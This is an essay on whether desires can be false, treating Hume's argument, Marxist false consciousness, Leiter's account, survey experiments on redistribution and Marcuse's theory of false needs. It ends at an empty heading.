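# Can a desire be false? False needs, false consciousness and the judgment of what people really want

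## What it could mean to call a desire false

Critics of a society often claim that its members want things they do not really want, or feel a need for things they do not need. Moralists have said this about luxury for centuries, and since Marx social theorists have said it about whole economies. The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse gave the best-known modern version. He called a felt need false when social interests that keep a person unfree have imposed it, even if satisfying it is pleasant. The usual reply is that nobody knows what a person wants better than that person does. But it is not obvious that calling a desire false means anything, and neither side can be right unless it does.

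Truth and falsity seem to belong to beliefs rather than desires. Suppose Sam believes that it is sunny in London when it is raining. His belief is false and he ought to change it. If he instead wants it to be sunny, the rain frustrates his desire but gives him no good reason to drop it. Lauria (2017), in *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, uses this example to explain what philosophers call direction of fit, the idea that a belief should fit the world, whereas the world should fit a desire. Leiter (2025), in *How Are Ideologies False?*, a study of Marx's theory of ideology, holds that desires and emotions can be satisfied or frustrated, pleasant or painful, but that only beliefs can be false. If that is right, "false desire" is either a confusion or shorthand for some other complaint.

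### Hume's argument

The classic argument for this view comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume treats truth as accurate copying, so a judgment is false when it disagrees with what it copies. He calls a passion (his word for emotions and desires alike) an "original existence", meaning that it doesn't copy anything. Anger is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. Since a passion copies nothing, it cannot disagree with the facts, and so it cannot contradict truth or reason.

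Hume accepts that people call passions unreasonable, but he thinks they can mean only two things by it. The passion may rest on a false belief that something exists, as when someone dreads a burglar who is not in the house. Or the person may choose means that will not bring about the end. *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later part of the *Treatise*, combines both errors in one example. A man sees a disagreeable fruit from a distance, takes it to be delicious, and then goes the wrong way about reaching it. He stops longing for it once he is convinced that it is bad. Hume holds that both errors lie in the man's judgment, and that attributing them to his desire is a "figurative and improper way of speaking".

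This leaves no room to criticize an end that rests on no factual mistake. Hume accepts that consequence when he says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. More relevant here, he adds in the same paragraph that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer what we ourselves acknowledge to be our lesser good. On this view, a person can knowingly want what is bad for them without making any mistake.

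The premise about copying is the weak part of Hume's argument. Anger is usually about something, and so is a desire for tea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), most theories take desires to be directed at conceivable states of affairs, so if Nora wants tea, there is a fact about whether owning a cup would satisfy her or whether she would have to drink it. Interpreters still disagree about how to read Hume's argument and whether it is sound, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. But the conclusion that desires are neither true nor false probably doesn't need the premise. "Close the window" is about something and is still neither true nor false, and *Desire* compares desires to imperative sentences like this one.

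A more serious challenge comes from philosophers who think that to want something is to see it as good. In the simplest version of this view, wanting a thing is believing it good, so a desire for something bad would be false in the ordinary sense. David Lewis showed that a precise form of the view leads to inconsistencies within standard decision theory, though others have defended reformulated versions. Another objection is that rats seem to want to get away from cats without having any notion of goodness. Lauria also rejects the view, and holds that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. But he still thinks, as Hume does not, that a desire can be correct or incorrect regardless of whether it is satisfied. For example, a vicious person may get everything they wrongly desire while a virtuous person is unlucky.

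A critic may gain little from being able to call a desire false. To show that a desire is incorrect, she first needs a theory of what is good or what ought to be. She would need the same theory if she agreed with Hume that desires are never false and said only that some are for bad things.

Hume's claim that the longing ceases once the mistake comes to light is a claim about psychology, and it looks too simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire describes Timothy Schroeder's theory that new desires form by association. A small child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence regularly goes with both. In time the child comes to want her there for her own sake. If adult wants can form in this way, a want that began as a means to something else may persist after the person has given up the belief that supported it.

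### Wants, needs and interests

A desire, or want, is an attitude that disposes a person to seek something, whether or not it is good for them. This is close to the most widely held theory, according to which wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it. For example, Janet may want a mango but not feel like going to the shop.

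A need is something a person must have, but philosophers disagree about whether a need is always for some further end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* contrasts the views of Brian Barry and David Wiggins. Barry thinks it always is. If Mary needs a hat, one can ask what for, and the answer might be that she burns easily. Wiggins replies that there is also a categorical sense, in which a need is whatever a human being must have to avoid harm. Asking what such a need is for is out of place, as it would be to ask what a baby needs a clean diaper for.

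The dispute matters to whether a desire can be false because "I need this", unlike a bare want, is a claim that can be wrong. On Barry's reading, one checks whether the thing is necessary for the end. On Wiggins's reading, one must also know what counts as harm to a human being, and people agree about that easily for food and water but less easily for other things. The border between wants and needs also changes over time. People once thought of refrigerators and internet access as things one might like to have, and many now count them as needs.

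A person's interests are the things that would benefit them, whether or not those things interest them. Leiter divides interests into intrinsic ones, which are good for the person in themselves or essential to survival, and extrinsic ones, which are the means to these. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes something an intrinsic interest. Subjectivists about well-being hold that a thing is good for someone only because they favour it, or would favour it under suitable conditions. Objectivists hold that some things are good for people even if they don't want them.

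Leiter points out that some subjectivists, like objectivists, can say that people are wrong about their own interests. If a person's interests are what they would want under better conditions, they can be wrong about them because they may not know what they would want then. Error is impossible only if a person's interests consist of their actual desires, as revealed by their choices. Leiter finds that view implausible because people choose in ignorance, and satisfying the resulting desires can be bad for them in ways they would recognise if they knew more.

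A need also doesn't automatically outrank a want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on needs describes James Griffin's example of a group of scholars who must choose between a bigger library and exercise equipment for their health. The equipment is more plausibly a need, but the scholars care more about the library, and Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that anyone has a duty to give them the equipment instead. Overriding their choice for their own good would be paternalistic.

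A stated preference is what a person says they want. A revealed preference is what observers infer that person wants from their choices. A reflectively endorsed preference is what the person stands by after informed and unpressured thought. One person can have a different preference of each kind. For example, a man tells his colleagues that he likes to spend his evenings reading, but most nights he watches videos on his phone until twelve. On holiday, rested and with nobody to impress, he thinks it over and decides he would rather go to bed at ten.

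Even a person's behaviour may not reveal a single preference. In a 1971 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a choice between two bets with almost the same expected value, around four dollars, but different maximum wins and losses. When the same people bid for the right to play each bet, they were often willing to pay more for the one they had not chosen, so their choices and their bids indicated opposite preferences.

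### Five charges

"False" can mean untrue, as in a false statement, or not real, as in a false tooth. People who speak of what someone "really" wants often shift between these senses, and they can mean at least five different criticisms by the phrase.

Calling a desire false can mean that it rests on a false belief. Hume allows this charge, though he notes that the falsity lies in the belief. To support it, a critic must show both that the belief is false and that the desire depends on it. The belief can be checked against the facts, and the dependence is shown when the person learns the truth and loses the desire.

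Calling a desire false sometimes means that the person misreports what they want. Such a report can be literally false, either because the person is insincere or because they know themselves poorly. Other evidence of what they want includes what they do when the thing is easy to get, whether the thought of it pleases them, and how often they think about it. No single sign is decisive. Janet may want a mango and still stay at home, and action can also suggest a desire that the person does not have. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting in a merely behavioural sense, in which a person is for some reason disposed to try to get a thing, from a more robust wanting, in which the thing genuinely attracts them. He draws this distinction to defend the desire-satisfaction theory, which in its simplest form holds that a person's welfare depends on how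 far they get what they want.

Calling a desire bad for the person is another, separate claim. A smoker may know the mortality figures, report her craving accurately and still want what harms her. Medical facts are evidence of harm only when combined with some view of well-being. A subjectivist will look for damage to other things the smoker wants, or would want under suitable conditions, while an objectivist may count the damage to her health as harm whatever she wants.

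A desire can also be called false because other people implanted it. Showing this takes historical evidence about who promoted the thing, who stood to gain, and whether the person would have wanted it without their efforts. But the charge easily applies to too many desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire gives the example of Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win for its own sake. He was not born wanting that, and the same is true of most of what adults care about. Parents who teach a child to love music have implanted a desire too. A critic therefore also has to explain what was wrong with the process or the result, and the argument depends mostly on that explanation.

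Finally, a critic may predict that the person would give up the desire on reflection. The best evidence is what the person concludes after getting the facts and some time free of pressure. Usually nobody has run that test, so the critic is guessing at its outcome. Theories of informed desire also differ over how much information and what kind of thinking the test should include. A desire can fail the test without resting on a false belief, because the person had never weighed it against the other things they care about.

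### The overtime case

All five charges apply, or seem to apply, to an invented case. A worker earns 3,600 dollars a year in overtime to replace her car every three years. She believes keeping the old car would cost 4,000 dollars a year in repairs, but the true figure is 900. She still wants the new car after she is told this. When asked on a quiet evening, she says she would rather have the hours with her children.

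Her estimate of the repair bill could be called a false belief, and it is the only part of the case that an outsider could settle with invoices. By her figures, replacing the car saves 400 dollars a year, but by the true ones it leaves her 2,700 dollars a year worse off, or 8,100 over each three-year cycle, assuming the two cars cost the same in every other way. In Leiter's terms, this is a mistake about an extrinsic interest, because she misjudged the means to cheap transport.

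Her reaction to the correction complicates that charge. She still wants a new car after learning of her mistake, whereas Hume's fruit-lover stops longing for the fruit once he learns of his. The saving may never have been her main reason. Or it may have been, but after several new cars she has come to like having one for its own sake, as we would expect on Schroeder's theory. Or another false belief may be sustaining her desire, such as one about how safe the old car is. On Hume's view, reason could still correct her desire only in the last case.

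One might suspect that her desire to replace the car every three years was implanted, because people tend to pick up an interval like that from somewhere. A dealer's finance plan or her colleagues' cars would be obvious sources, but the facts of the case don't show where she got it.

Someone might say the desire is bad for her because of the hours it takes. An objectivist might count time with her children as a good she is losing, whether or not she minds. For a subjectivist, it depends on how she ranks those hours against the car, or would rank them under suitable conditions. Both have to consider the pleasure she takes in the car, and they should not assume that her children would notice the extra time with her.

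Her answer on the quiet evening is the hardest fact to interpret because it invites two conflicting charges. If it expresses what she would stand by after informed and unpressured thought, then her desire for the car, or at least her willingness to work for it, has failed the test of reflection. But the answer is also a stated preference, and it may itself misreport what she wants. Parents know what they ought to say about their children, and her revealed preference is consistently for the overtime. Heathwood's distinction allows a third reading, in which she wants the overtime only in the behavioural sense and nothing about it attracts her. Asking her the same question after three months without the extra shifts, with the old car still on the road, might help to separate these readings.

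## False consciousness as mistaken belief about one's interests

Someone who agrees with Hume that desires are never false can still criticize what people want by criticizing the beliefs behind it. Marxists have developed this approach further than anyone else. They usually use "false consciousness" to mean a mistaken belief about one's own interests that helps to sustain a social order harmful to the believer. A man who buys the wrong insurance because he misread the policy is mistaken about his interests, but it would be odd to call this false consciousness, because his mistake doesn't help to sustain such an order.

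### From Engels to Lukacs

McCarney (2005), in *Ideology and False Consciousness*, points out that the phrase "false consciousness" occurs nowhere in Marx's work, though many readers attribute it to him. McCarney traces it to a single remark in the correspondence of Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels. In *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a letter of July 1893, Engels describes ideology as something a thinker does consciously but with a false consciousness, because he doesn't know his real motives and imagines other motives in their place.

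Engels is writing here about intellectuals who are mistaken about why they think as they do. His example is the historian who treats Adam Smith's victory over earlier economists as a triumph of correct thinking, when on Engels's account it reflected a change in the economy. If correct thinking had been enough, he jokes, Richard the Lionheart could have introduced free trade instead of going on crusade and spared Europe five hundred years of misery. The passage contains nothing about workers who misjudge what is good for them. Scholars disagree about whether Marx shared even this much of the idea. McCarney denies that Marx saw ideology as a matter of true and false belief, while Pines, in *Ideology and False Consciousness* (also the title of McCarney's essay), argues that he did.

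The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukacs brought the term closer to its present meaning. In *Class Consciousness*, Lukacs (1920) cites Engels's letter but applies the term to whole classes. He compares what the members of a class think with what they would think if they could assess their situation and the interests arising from it. He "imputes" these better-informed thoughts to the class, and insists that they are neither the sum nor the average of what its members actually think.

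One of Lukacs's examples comes from Marx. A wage looks like payment for a whole day's work, although on Marx's theory the employer keeps part of what the work produces. Under slavery, by contrast, even the part of the work that covers the slave's keep looks unpaid. Nobody has to lie for such beliefs to arise, and Lukacs thinks they can be quite understandable in people who see society from one position within it. He also finds false consciousness among the owners of capital, who could not explain economic crises without giving up their own point of view.

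Nobody can interview people about thoughts they would have had, so the theorist has to supply them. Lukacs was confident about doing so because he believed that Marxists occupied the standpoint of the proletariat, which he took to be privileged. Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, a summary of his 1996 book on false consciousness, denies that this standpoint is privileged but doesn't think critics need it to be. People regularly decide that they used to think or feel wrongly about something, so in principle they can reach the same judgment about others. But they have to justify it with something other than a claim about someone's standpoint.

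### Geuss's three kinds of falsity

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three ways a "form of consciousness", a connected set of beliefs and attitudes, can be false. The book is a study of the Frankfurt School, the group of German social theorists to which Marcuse belonged.

A form of consciousness is false in the epistemic sense when people are mistaken about the standing of their own beliefs, for example because they take a value judgment for a statement of fact. It is false in the functional sense when they are mistaken about what the beliefs do in society, for example because they don't notice that the beliefs help make domination look legitimate. It is false in the genetic sense when people accept it from motives they could not acknowledge. If they did acknowledge those motives, they would see that they had no good reason to accept that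 form of consciousness. Engels's thinker, who doesn't know what motivates him, has false consciousness in the genetic sense.

Leiter doubts that any of these quite captures what Marx objected to. Geuss lists the belief that what benefits one group benefits everybody as an epistemic mistake, but to Leiter it looks like an ordinary false belief about who benefits, rather than a confusion about what kind of belief it is. Stretching the epistemic category to include it would make the category cover every ideology, because anyone who holds a false belief on apparently good grounds is mistaken about those grounds in some way.

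The genetic kind creates a different problem for anyone who wants to show that a desire rests on a falsehood, because a belief with a suspicious origin can still be true. Rosen imagines people who know no scientific astronomy but believe that the earth goes round the sun, because in their minds the sun stands for their king and the earth for everyone he rules. Their belief is true, though their reasons for it are terrible. Similarly, Leiter notes that somebody may well have made money from Covid-19 vaccines, but that this is compatible with the vaccines having prevented a great many deaths. The critic has good reason to check such a belief, but can't conclude from its origin alone that it is false.

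### The Interests Mistake and the Necessity Mistake

Leiter's own account starts from the view that attitudes are neither true nor false. If someone believes that bad luck explains why some people are poor, and feels regret about it, only the belief can be false, and perhaps only part of it. Suppose unequal talent plays some role in who ends up poor but is not the main reason. Then someone who thinks it is the main reason has one central belief wrong and several related ones right. It is therefore usually an exaggeration to call a whole outlook false, and a careful critic will identify the belief she objects to.

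According to Leiter, Marx objected mainly to two sorts of mistaken belief. In what Leiter calls the Interests Mistake, people believe an arrangement benefits everyone when it benefits only one class. In the Necessity Mistake, they believe an arrangement is natural or unavoidable when it is a product of history that could have been different.

Leiter's example of the Interests Mistake is the French Revolution as Marx saw it. The bourgeoisie, the rising class of property owners, needed peasants and urban workers to fight the monarchy. It presented its own programme of personal freedoms, property rights and a somewhat wider vote as the emancipation of everybody. Marx thought these reforms made a real difference only to people who already had money and education or could easily get them, which excluded the peasants and urban workers. They were right that they were badly off under the king but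 wrong about the remedy, so in Leiter's terms they understood their intrinsic interests and were mistaken about an extrinsic one.

The Necessity Mistake appears in Marx's attack on the English economist Thomas Malthus. Malthus argued that luxury spending by landlords and financiers kept the economy going, so a healthy society had to protect their wealth. He also argued that helping the poor would only lead them to have more children, which would eventually cancel the benefit and leave them worse off. Poor people who accepted these arguments could know exactly how miserable they were and still conclude that nothing could be done about it. If Marx was right that something could be done, they were again wrong about an extrinsic interest, because they failed to see that a different economic system would have met their needs.

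Most mistakes about what is natural have nothing to do with ideology. Leiter holds that Malthus's errors count as ideological because they favoured a dominant class at the expense of a much larger one. So a critic cannot recognise an ideology without a view about what is really in people's interests. Leiter's example is the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who claims that a liberal elite passes off its own interests as those of ordinary Americans. This claim has the form of the Interests Mistake, and many Marxists would agree that some elite is doing this. But they think the elite is the owners of capital, and that most people would benefit from public ownership rather than from Carlson's policies. Neither side can settle the disagreement by accusing the other's followers of false consciousness.

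Leiter extends the account to morality. Even if moral attitudes such as respect for private property are neither true nor false, the belief that rules protecting property favour no particular class can be false, and Marx thought it was. Leiter thinks Marx would have accepted that capitalism benefited most people compared with feudalism, so the belief need not always have been false. A moral code that once served the majority could later harm them.

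### How to test the charge

Leiter's account suggests a procedure, though he doesn't set one out. A hypothetical shop assistant earns the minimum wage and opposes raising it because she thinks a rise would be bad for people like her.

1. State the belief. "Bad for people like her" is too vague, so the critic asks what she expects to happen. She says that she would end up with less money.
2. Find the causal claim in it. She thinks that if the minimum goes up by a dollar, her employer will cut her hours so much that she loses more than she gains.
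3. Check the claim. The critic looks at hours and pay in similar shops in places where the minimum did go up.
4. If the claim is false, correct it. It isn't enough for the assistant to hear the figures. She has to believe them.
5. See whether the want changes. Opinions drift for all sorts of reasons, so it is best to compare her with similar people who never saw the figures.

If the assistant's employer really would cut her hours that much, the critic was wrong and should say so. If the employer would not, and the assistant drops her opposition when she learns this, her opposition probably did depend on the mistake, and the charge of false consciousness was fair.

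If she accepts the correction but still opposes the wage rise, the result is awkward for the critic. She may have another belief that supports her view, for instance that the shop would close, and the critic can test that belief in the same way. Or she may think that governments have no business setting wages, whatever it costs her. A critic who would have taken a change of mind as confirming the charge can't also treat her persistence as a sign of deeper delusion, because then both outcomes would confirm the charge, so neither would test it.

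### What happened when economists corrected people's beliefs

Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, ran something close to this test on thousands of Americans, although they were not studying false consciousness. The richest 1 percent of American families received 9.0 percent of pre-tax income in 1970 and 22.4 percent in 2012. Yet support for redistribution in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, had fallen slightly since the 1970s, even among people who said their own income was below average. One possible explanation was that people didn't know how unequal the country had become.

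Between January 2011 and August 2012 the economists recruited just over 4,000 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave a randomly chosen half of them some information. These participants entered their household income and saw what share of households earned more than they did, and what they would have earned if the growth since 1980 had gone equally to all income levels. They saw a chart showing that the American economy had grown faster when top tax rates were high. They also learned that the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die, affected only the largest 0.1 percent of estates. The control group went straight to the questions about inequality and policy.

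| Response | Control group | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10.4 points |
| Inequality has increased | 73.8% | +12.0 points |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74.0% | +5.0 points |
| Preferred average tax rate on the richest 1 percent | 30.2% | +0.9 points |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69.0% | +3.3 points |
| The estate tax should rise | 17.1% | +35.7 points |
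| Plans to vote Democrat in 2012 | 52.9% | +1.5 points (not significant) |

So the information changed what people thought about inequality much more than it changed what they wanted the government to do, except about the estate tax. The economists compared each effect with the gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group. The effect on whether people saw inequality as very serious was 36 percent of that gap, and the effects on the two income tax questions were about 10 percent. The estate tax effect was twice the gap, and had hardly faded when the economists surveyed the participants again a month later.

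The estate tax result resembles Hume's example of the man and his fruit. People had greatly overestimated how many estates paid the tax, and many changed their minds when they learned the truth. But the correction may not explain the whole change, because the original slide also told participants that the tax helps people move up between generations. A purely factual version with no emotional content raised support by 50 percent, whereas the original had more than doubled it.

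Further experiments by Kuziemko and colleagues, with about 6,000 new participants, suggest that distrust of government kept information about inequality from having more effect on people's views of the other policies. More than 89 percent of their respondents agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their biggest donors. Trust in government was already low, at 15.8 percent, and the original information about inequality had lowered it by about 3 points. In one follow-up, the economists lowered trust further by asking about such things as lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. Support then fell for every anti-poverty policy they asked about except the minimum wage, which involves no direct payment from the government. In another, they showed people what programmes such as food stamps would provide for a poor family, and support for most of the programmes rose.

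A person can therefore learn that inequality has grown, worry about it more, and still oppose higher taxes because she expects politicians to waste the money or keep it. Her opposition then rests on a belief about means, the type of belief Leiter thinks Marx was mostly concerned with. But the experiments did not show that this belief is false. Someone who inferred false consciousness from her opposition to redistribution would have been looking at the wrong belief, and she might not have held a false one.

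Other experiments that Kuziemko and colleagues review have similarly mixed results. In one, by Guillermo Cruces, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Martin Tetaz, most poor people thought they were better off than they were, and learning their actual place in the income distribution made them more supportive of anti-poverty policies. This is probably the closest result to a Marxian one in this literature. But when James Kuklinski and his co-authors corrected wildly inaccurate beliefs about who receives welfare and how much it costs, people's preferences didn't change.

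There are several reasons to be cautious about the main study. The participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. Among those assigned to see the information, 20 percent gave up before the end, compared with 9 percent of the control group, although the economists found little sign that particular kinds of people were more likely to leave. More importantly here, some of the information did not correct a false belief. The chart of tax rates and growth showed only a correlation, and the calculation of what people "would have" earned ignored any effect of redistribution on growth. The economists acknowledge that they simplified because they wanted to find out whether anything would shift people's preferences. But a critic who used the same slides to cure false consciousness might replace one doubtful belief with another. The economists also did not work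 out whether the participants would personally gain from the policies, so the results don't show who was opposing their own interests.

### Where the test gives out

The shop assistant's belief concerns one employer and one wage. Marx's critics and defenders disagree about whether an entire economic system benefits most of the people who live under it, which no controlled experiment can test. Leiter leaves this causal question open. He points out that a defender of capitalism can say that property rights and free contracts make everyone better off because they lead a society to produce more. Marx agreed that no other system had developed technology so effectively, and he thought communism would be impossible without the wealth capitalism had created. But he also thought, in the middle of the nineteenth century, that capitalism had almost completed this development. Leiter says he was wrong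 about that, so a factory worker of the time who expected capitalism to produce much more growth had a more accurate belief on that point than Marx did.

Rosen objects to the way the theory of ideology explains why oppressed people accept the system. He quotes the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, who said that we need to explain why most hungry people don't steal, rather than why some do. According to the theory, the oppressed accept the system because they have false beliefs, and societies produce these beliefs because they need them to survive. Rosen has no great quarrel with the notion of false consciousness, but he sees no good evidence for the second claim. Biologists can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves, since natural selection explains how such a benefit could produce the neck. Marxists have no comparable account of how a society's need for a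 belief causes people to hold it. Rulers often control newspapers and schools, but Rosen replies that this leaves open the harder question of why people who lose out under the system would accept what they read there.

People who submit to oppression may not accept it. Rosen compares them to hostages held by a single gunman. The hostages may all know that they could overpower him together, but they have no way to coordinate, and whoever moves alone is likely to get shot. They submit without any false belief about their interests, so a test for such beliefs would come back negative, and correcting their beliefs would not free them.

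Roberts, in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, calls the textbook theory of false consciousness worthless and lists attacks on it from 1978 to 2022. But a critic who gives up the theory as an explanation of why oppressed people don't rebel can still show that a particular person wants a particular thing because of a false belief. She has to find that belief first, and can no longer take a short cut that Rosen describes, which is to infer that people must be deluded because they accept an oppressive society.

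Something may have gone wrong even when a person has made no mistake about how to get what she wants. Leiter attributes to Marx the view that human beings need food, shelter and rest, but also need to make things for reasons other than survival. As evidence, Leiter mentions cave paintings and other art made in very hard conditions. On this view, someone who has spent her whole life earning a wage might never realise she has this further need. Suppose such a worker says she has no wish to paint, build or write, and would rather watch television. She hasn't misjudged the means to an end, so the critic has no causal claim to check. Evidence that many people have valued creative work doesn't show that she is worse off without it. To show that, the critic needs a standard, based either on what she would want in better conditions or on a theory of what is good for human beings.

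Rosen suspects that most ideology is like this, more a matter of values and culture than of factual error. A critic can't avoid judging people's ends by sticking to mistakes about means, because, as Leiter notes, a mistake about the means to a worthless end hardly matters. The need to judge the end is just easier to overlook when the end is having enough to eat.

### The verdict on the overtime case

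In the overtime case, the causal claim is the woman's estimate of what repairs to the old car would cost, and the invoices show that it is wrong. But "false consciousness" would be a strong term for her mistake unless the mistake also helped to sustain a social order that harms her. Nothing in the case suggests that it did. There would be some evidence of this if, for example, most of her colleagues also overestimated their repair bills, and their employer kept wages low because he could count on them to want the extra shifts.

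She still wants the new car after the correction. The critic can apply the same test to any other belief that might sustain this want, such as her belief about the old car's resale value. But if she is right about everything that can be checked and still wants the new car, the test gives the critic no reason to call her want a mistake.

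## Marcuse's case that needs themselves can be false

Marcuse argued that a want can be at fault even when the person who has it holds no mistaken beliefs, and he thought this was true of most of what people in rich countries want. Solinas, in *Sui paradossi della critica esterna* ("On the Paradoxes of External Critique"), traces the view to the failure of Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer until they revolted. After the Second World War, workers in the West grew richer instead, and Marcuse concluded that their new comforts were keeping them from wanting a different society. The workers enjoyed these comforts and were right to think they lived better than before, so he needed a way to criticise a need without pointing to a mistaken belief.

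### The argument

Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, defines false needs as those "superimposed upon the individual by particular social interests in his repression". "Repression" is a broad term here. Parekh (1972), in *Utopianism and Manicheism*, notes that Marcuse uses it for any restraint, conscious or unconscious, whether it comes from outside the person or from within. Marcuse doesn't number his premises, but his argument goes roughly like this:

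1. Beyond the biological minimum, society shapes what people need. (Empirical.)
2. Some of these needs were imposed by groups that benefit from keeping people unfree. (Empirical, although "unfree" is already a criticism.)
3. People can get real pleasure from satisfying the imposed needs. (Empirical.)
4. By satisfying them, people help to perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice, and they become less able to see what is wrong with their society and change it. (Empirical as a claim about cause and effect, evaluative in assuming that something is wrong.)
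5. Happiness that has these effects is not worth protecting. (Evaluative.)
6. Therefore these needs are false, however pleasant it is to satisfy them. (Evaluative, because it depends on the fifth premise.)

Someone could accept the first four premises but reject the fifth, arguing that enjoying television is good for people even though it also suits the powerful. Marcuse knew what disagreeing would commit him to. In a 1969 passage that Solinas quotes, he asks whether exploitation stops being exploitation once people have comforts to make up for it. If it does, any oppression is justified as long as it keeps people content. If it doesn't, individuals are not the judges of their own happiness. Solinas takes Marcuse to accept the second answer.

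On a strict reading of the definition, a false need must have both a suspect origin and a bad effect, so a need with only one of these is not false. Suppose a toothpaste company persuades a whole country to brush twice a day. The company created the need and profits from it, but brushing makes nobody more miserable or less free. Or suppose a man learned card games from his grandfather and now plays every evening instead of going to union meetings. His card-playing may help to keep things as they are, but nobody with an interest in his obedience taught him to play.

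The origin of a need is hard to establish. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith also argued that advertising creates wants, but a sceptic can reply that people would want the same things without it. Marcuse answers that this objection misses the point, because people were being conditioned long before radio and television. He may be right, but his answer makes the second premise harder to test. If everyone has been conditioned since childhood, there are no unconditioned people whose needs we could compare with everyone else's.

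Marcuse counts as false most of the prevailing needs to relax, to have fun, to buy what the advertisements recommend, and to love and hate what others love and hate. He thinks only vital needs, which are food, clothing and housing at whatever level the society can attain, have an unqualified claim to be satisfied. That leaves many needs that are neither vital nor obviously false, such as a retired man's need to play the cello. Solinas objects that the boundaries of false needs are indeterminate, and perhaps impossible to determine. Marcuse himself gives this objection some support when he asks whether one can really distinguish the automobile as a nuisance from the automobile as a convenience.

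### Why a satisfied person is not a counterexample

A man might spend Saturday washing his car and the evening watching television with his family. He says he has never been happier, and a critic who follows him for a month finds no sign that he is pretending. Her findings don't count against Marcuse, because he already accepts in the third premise that satisfying a false need can be pleasant, and nothing in his argument suggests that the man is insincere.

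The man might reply that the car is part of who he is. But Marcuse expects people to "find their soul in their automobile", and holds that a need remains what it was from the beginning, however completely someone has made it their own. He says that such identification is real, not a delusion, and treats it as a more advanced stage of alienation. He even accepts that the man's way of life is good, and much better than what people had before, but thinks this is why it stands in the way of fundamental change.

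So this charge is quite different from the charge that a want rests on a false belief. Hume's fruit-lover and the shop assistant might both change their minds on learning the facts, but the man with the car has nothing to learn about his car. Marcuse does think that the man fails to recognise what is wrong with his society, but he sees this failure as a result of satisfying the need, and the need doesn't have to rest on it.

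Marcuse calls the man's condition "euphoria in unhappiness", which is ambiguous. If it means that the man feels miserable underneath, psychologists could look for signs of this, and finding none would be evidence against Marcuse. Solinas quotes a later passage of *One-Dimensional Man* that suggests this reading, where Marcuse describes happiness as a thin crust over fear, frustration and disgust. But "unhappiness" could also mean that the man's situation is bad whether or not he feels it. In that case, interviews could neither support nor refute the description.

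The argument can still be refuted, because its second and fourth premises are claims about society. If people with more comforts were just as able and willing to criticise their society as people with fewer, that would count against the fourth premise. Marcuse provides little evidence on this. In the introduction to *One-Dimensional Man* he says he has rarely given specific references, and that perhaps the most telling evidence comes from watching television or listening to the radio for an hour at a time over a couple of days. He describes his claims as hypotheses, "nothing more". He also says he will vacillate between two of them, that advanced industrial society can contain fundamental change for the foreseeable future and that some forces in it may break this containment.

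Later events counted against the first hypothesis. Solinas points out that mass protest movements, which Marcuse had not foreseen, spread internationally within a few years of the book's publication. By 1972 Marcuse himself thought that the fetish of consumption was weakening, and pointed to wildcat strikes and the demands of young workers. Many of the protesters were students whose parents paid their bills, so comfort had evidently not made them incapable of criticism. A defender can say that Marcuse described a tendency and that the students were exceptions to it. But then a person's comforts aren't enough to show that her critical abilities have suffered, and one has to examine the person herself.

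### The standard and its objectivity

To say that people live worse than they could, a critic needs a measure of how well they could live. Marcuse's measure is the optimal development of all individuals, given the best use of the material and intellectual resources available. In the introduction, he names two value judgments that it involves. One is that human life is worth living, or can and ought to be made so. The other is that a given society has specific possibilities for improving human life and specific ways of realising them. He thinks the critic has to demonstrate the second on empirical grounds.

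Parekh reconstructs the procedure as a kind of calculation. The critic sets aside how a society is currently organised, adds up its resources, and works out how much freedom and happiness they could provide. Because resources are limited, some restrictions would remain under any arrangement. Marcuse calls these "basic" repression, and he calls the restrictions that an unequal social structure adds "surplus" repression. Parekh also quotes the conditions that a proposed alternative has to meet. It must be possible at the existing level of material and intellectual culture, preserve and improve what the economy can already produce, and offer people a better chance to develop their needs and faculties freely.

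This is what Marcuse means when he calls the standard's objectivity historical. Suppose that in 1800 a country could feed, clothe and house everyone only if each adult worked sixty hours a week. A worker who felt a duty to work those hours would not have had a false need, or at least the hours would not be evidence of one. Now suppose that the same country can do this with twenty-five hours each, and people still work forty. Something other than scarcity must explain the extra fifteen hours. The correct judgment has changed because the facts about production have changed, and it doesn't depend on who is judging.

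But Marcuse overstates how much can be calculated. Even if the resources are calculable, as he says, it doesn't follow that the optimum is. People might spend the extra fifteen hours building hospitals, making cello strings or producing cars that their owners will replace after three years. To decide which of these hours are surplus repression, we have to know what counts as development, and we can't learn that from an inventory of steel and labour. We may or may not need a theory of human nature to know it. The optimum is also supposed to be for all individuals, but Marcuse's formula includes no way to weigh one person's development against another's when they conflict.

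The standard is clearest for basic needs. Almost everyone agrees that it is bad for people to go hungry when there is enough food, and Marcuse treats meeting vital needs, and then reducing toil and poverty, as universally valid aims. A society that leaves people hungry in order to make luxuries fails this standard on any plausible view of human development. But Marcuse's boldest claims are about people who have enough to eat.

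### Who decides?

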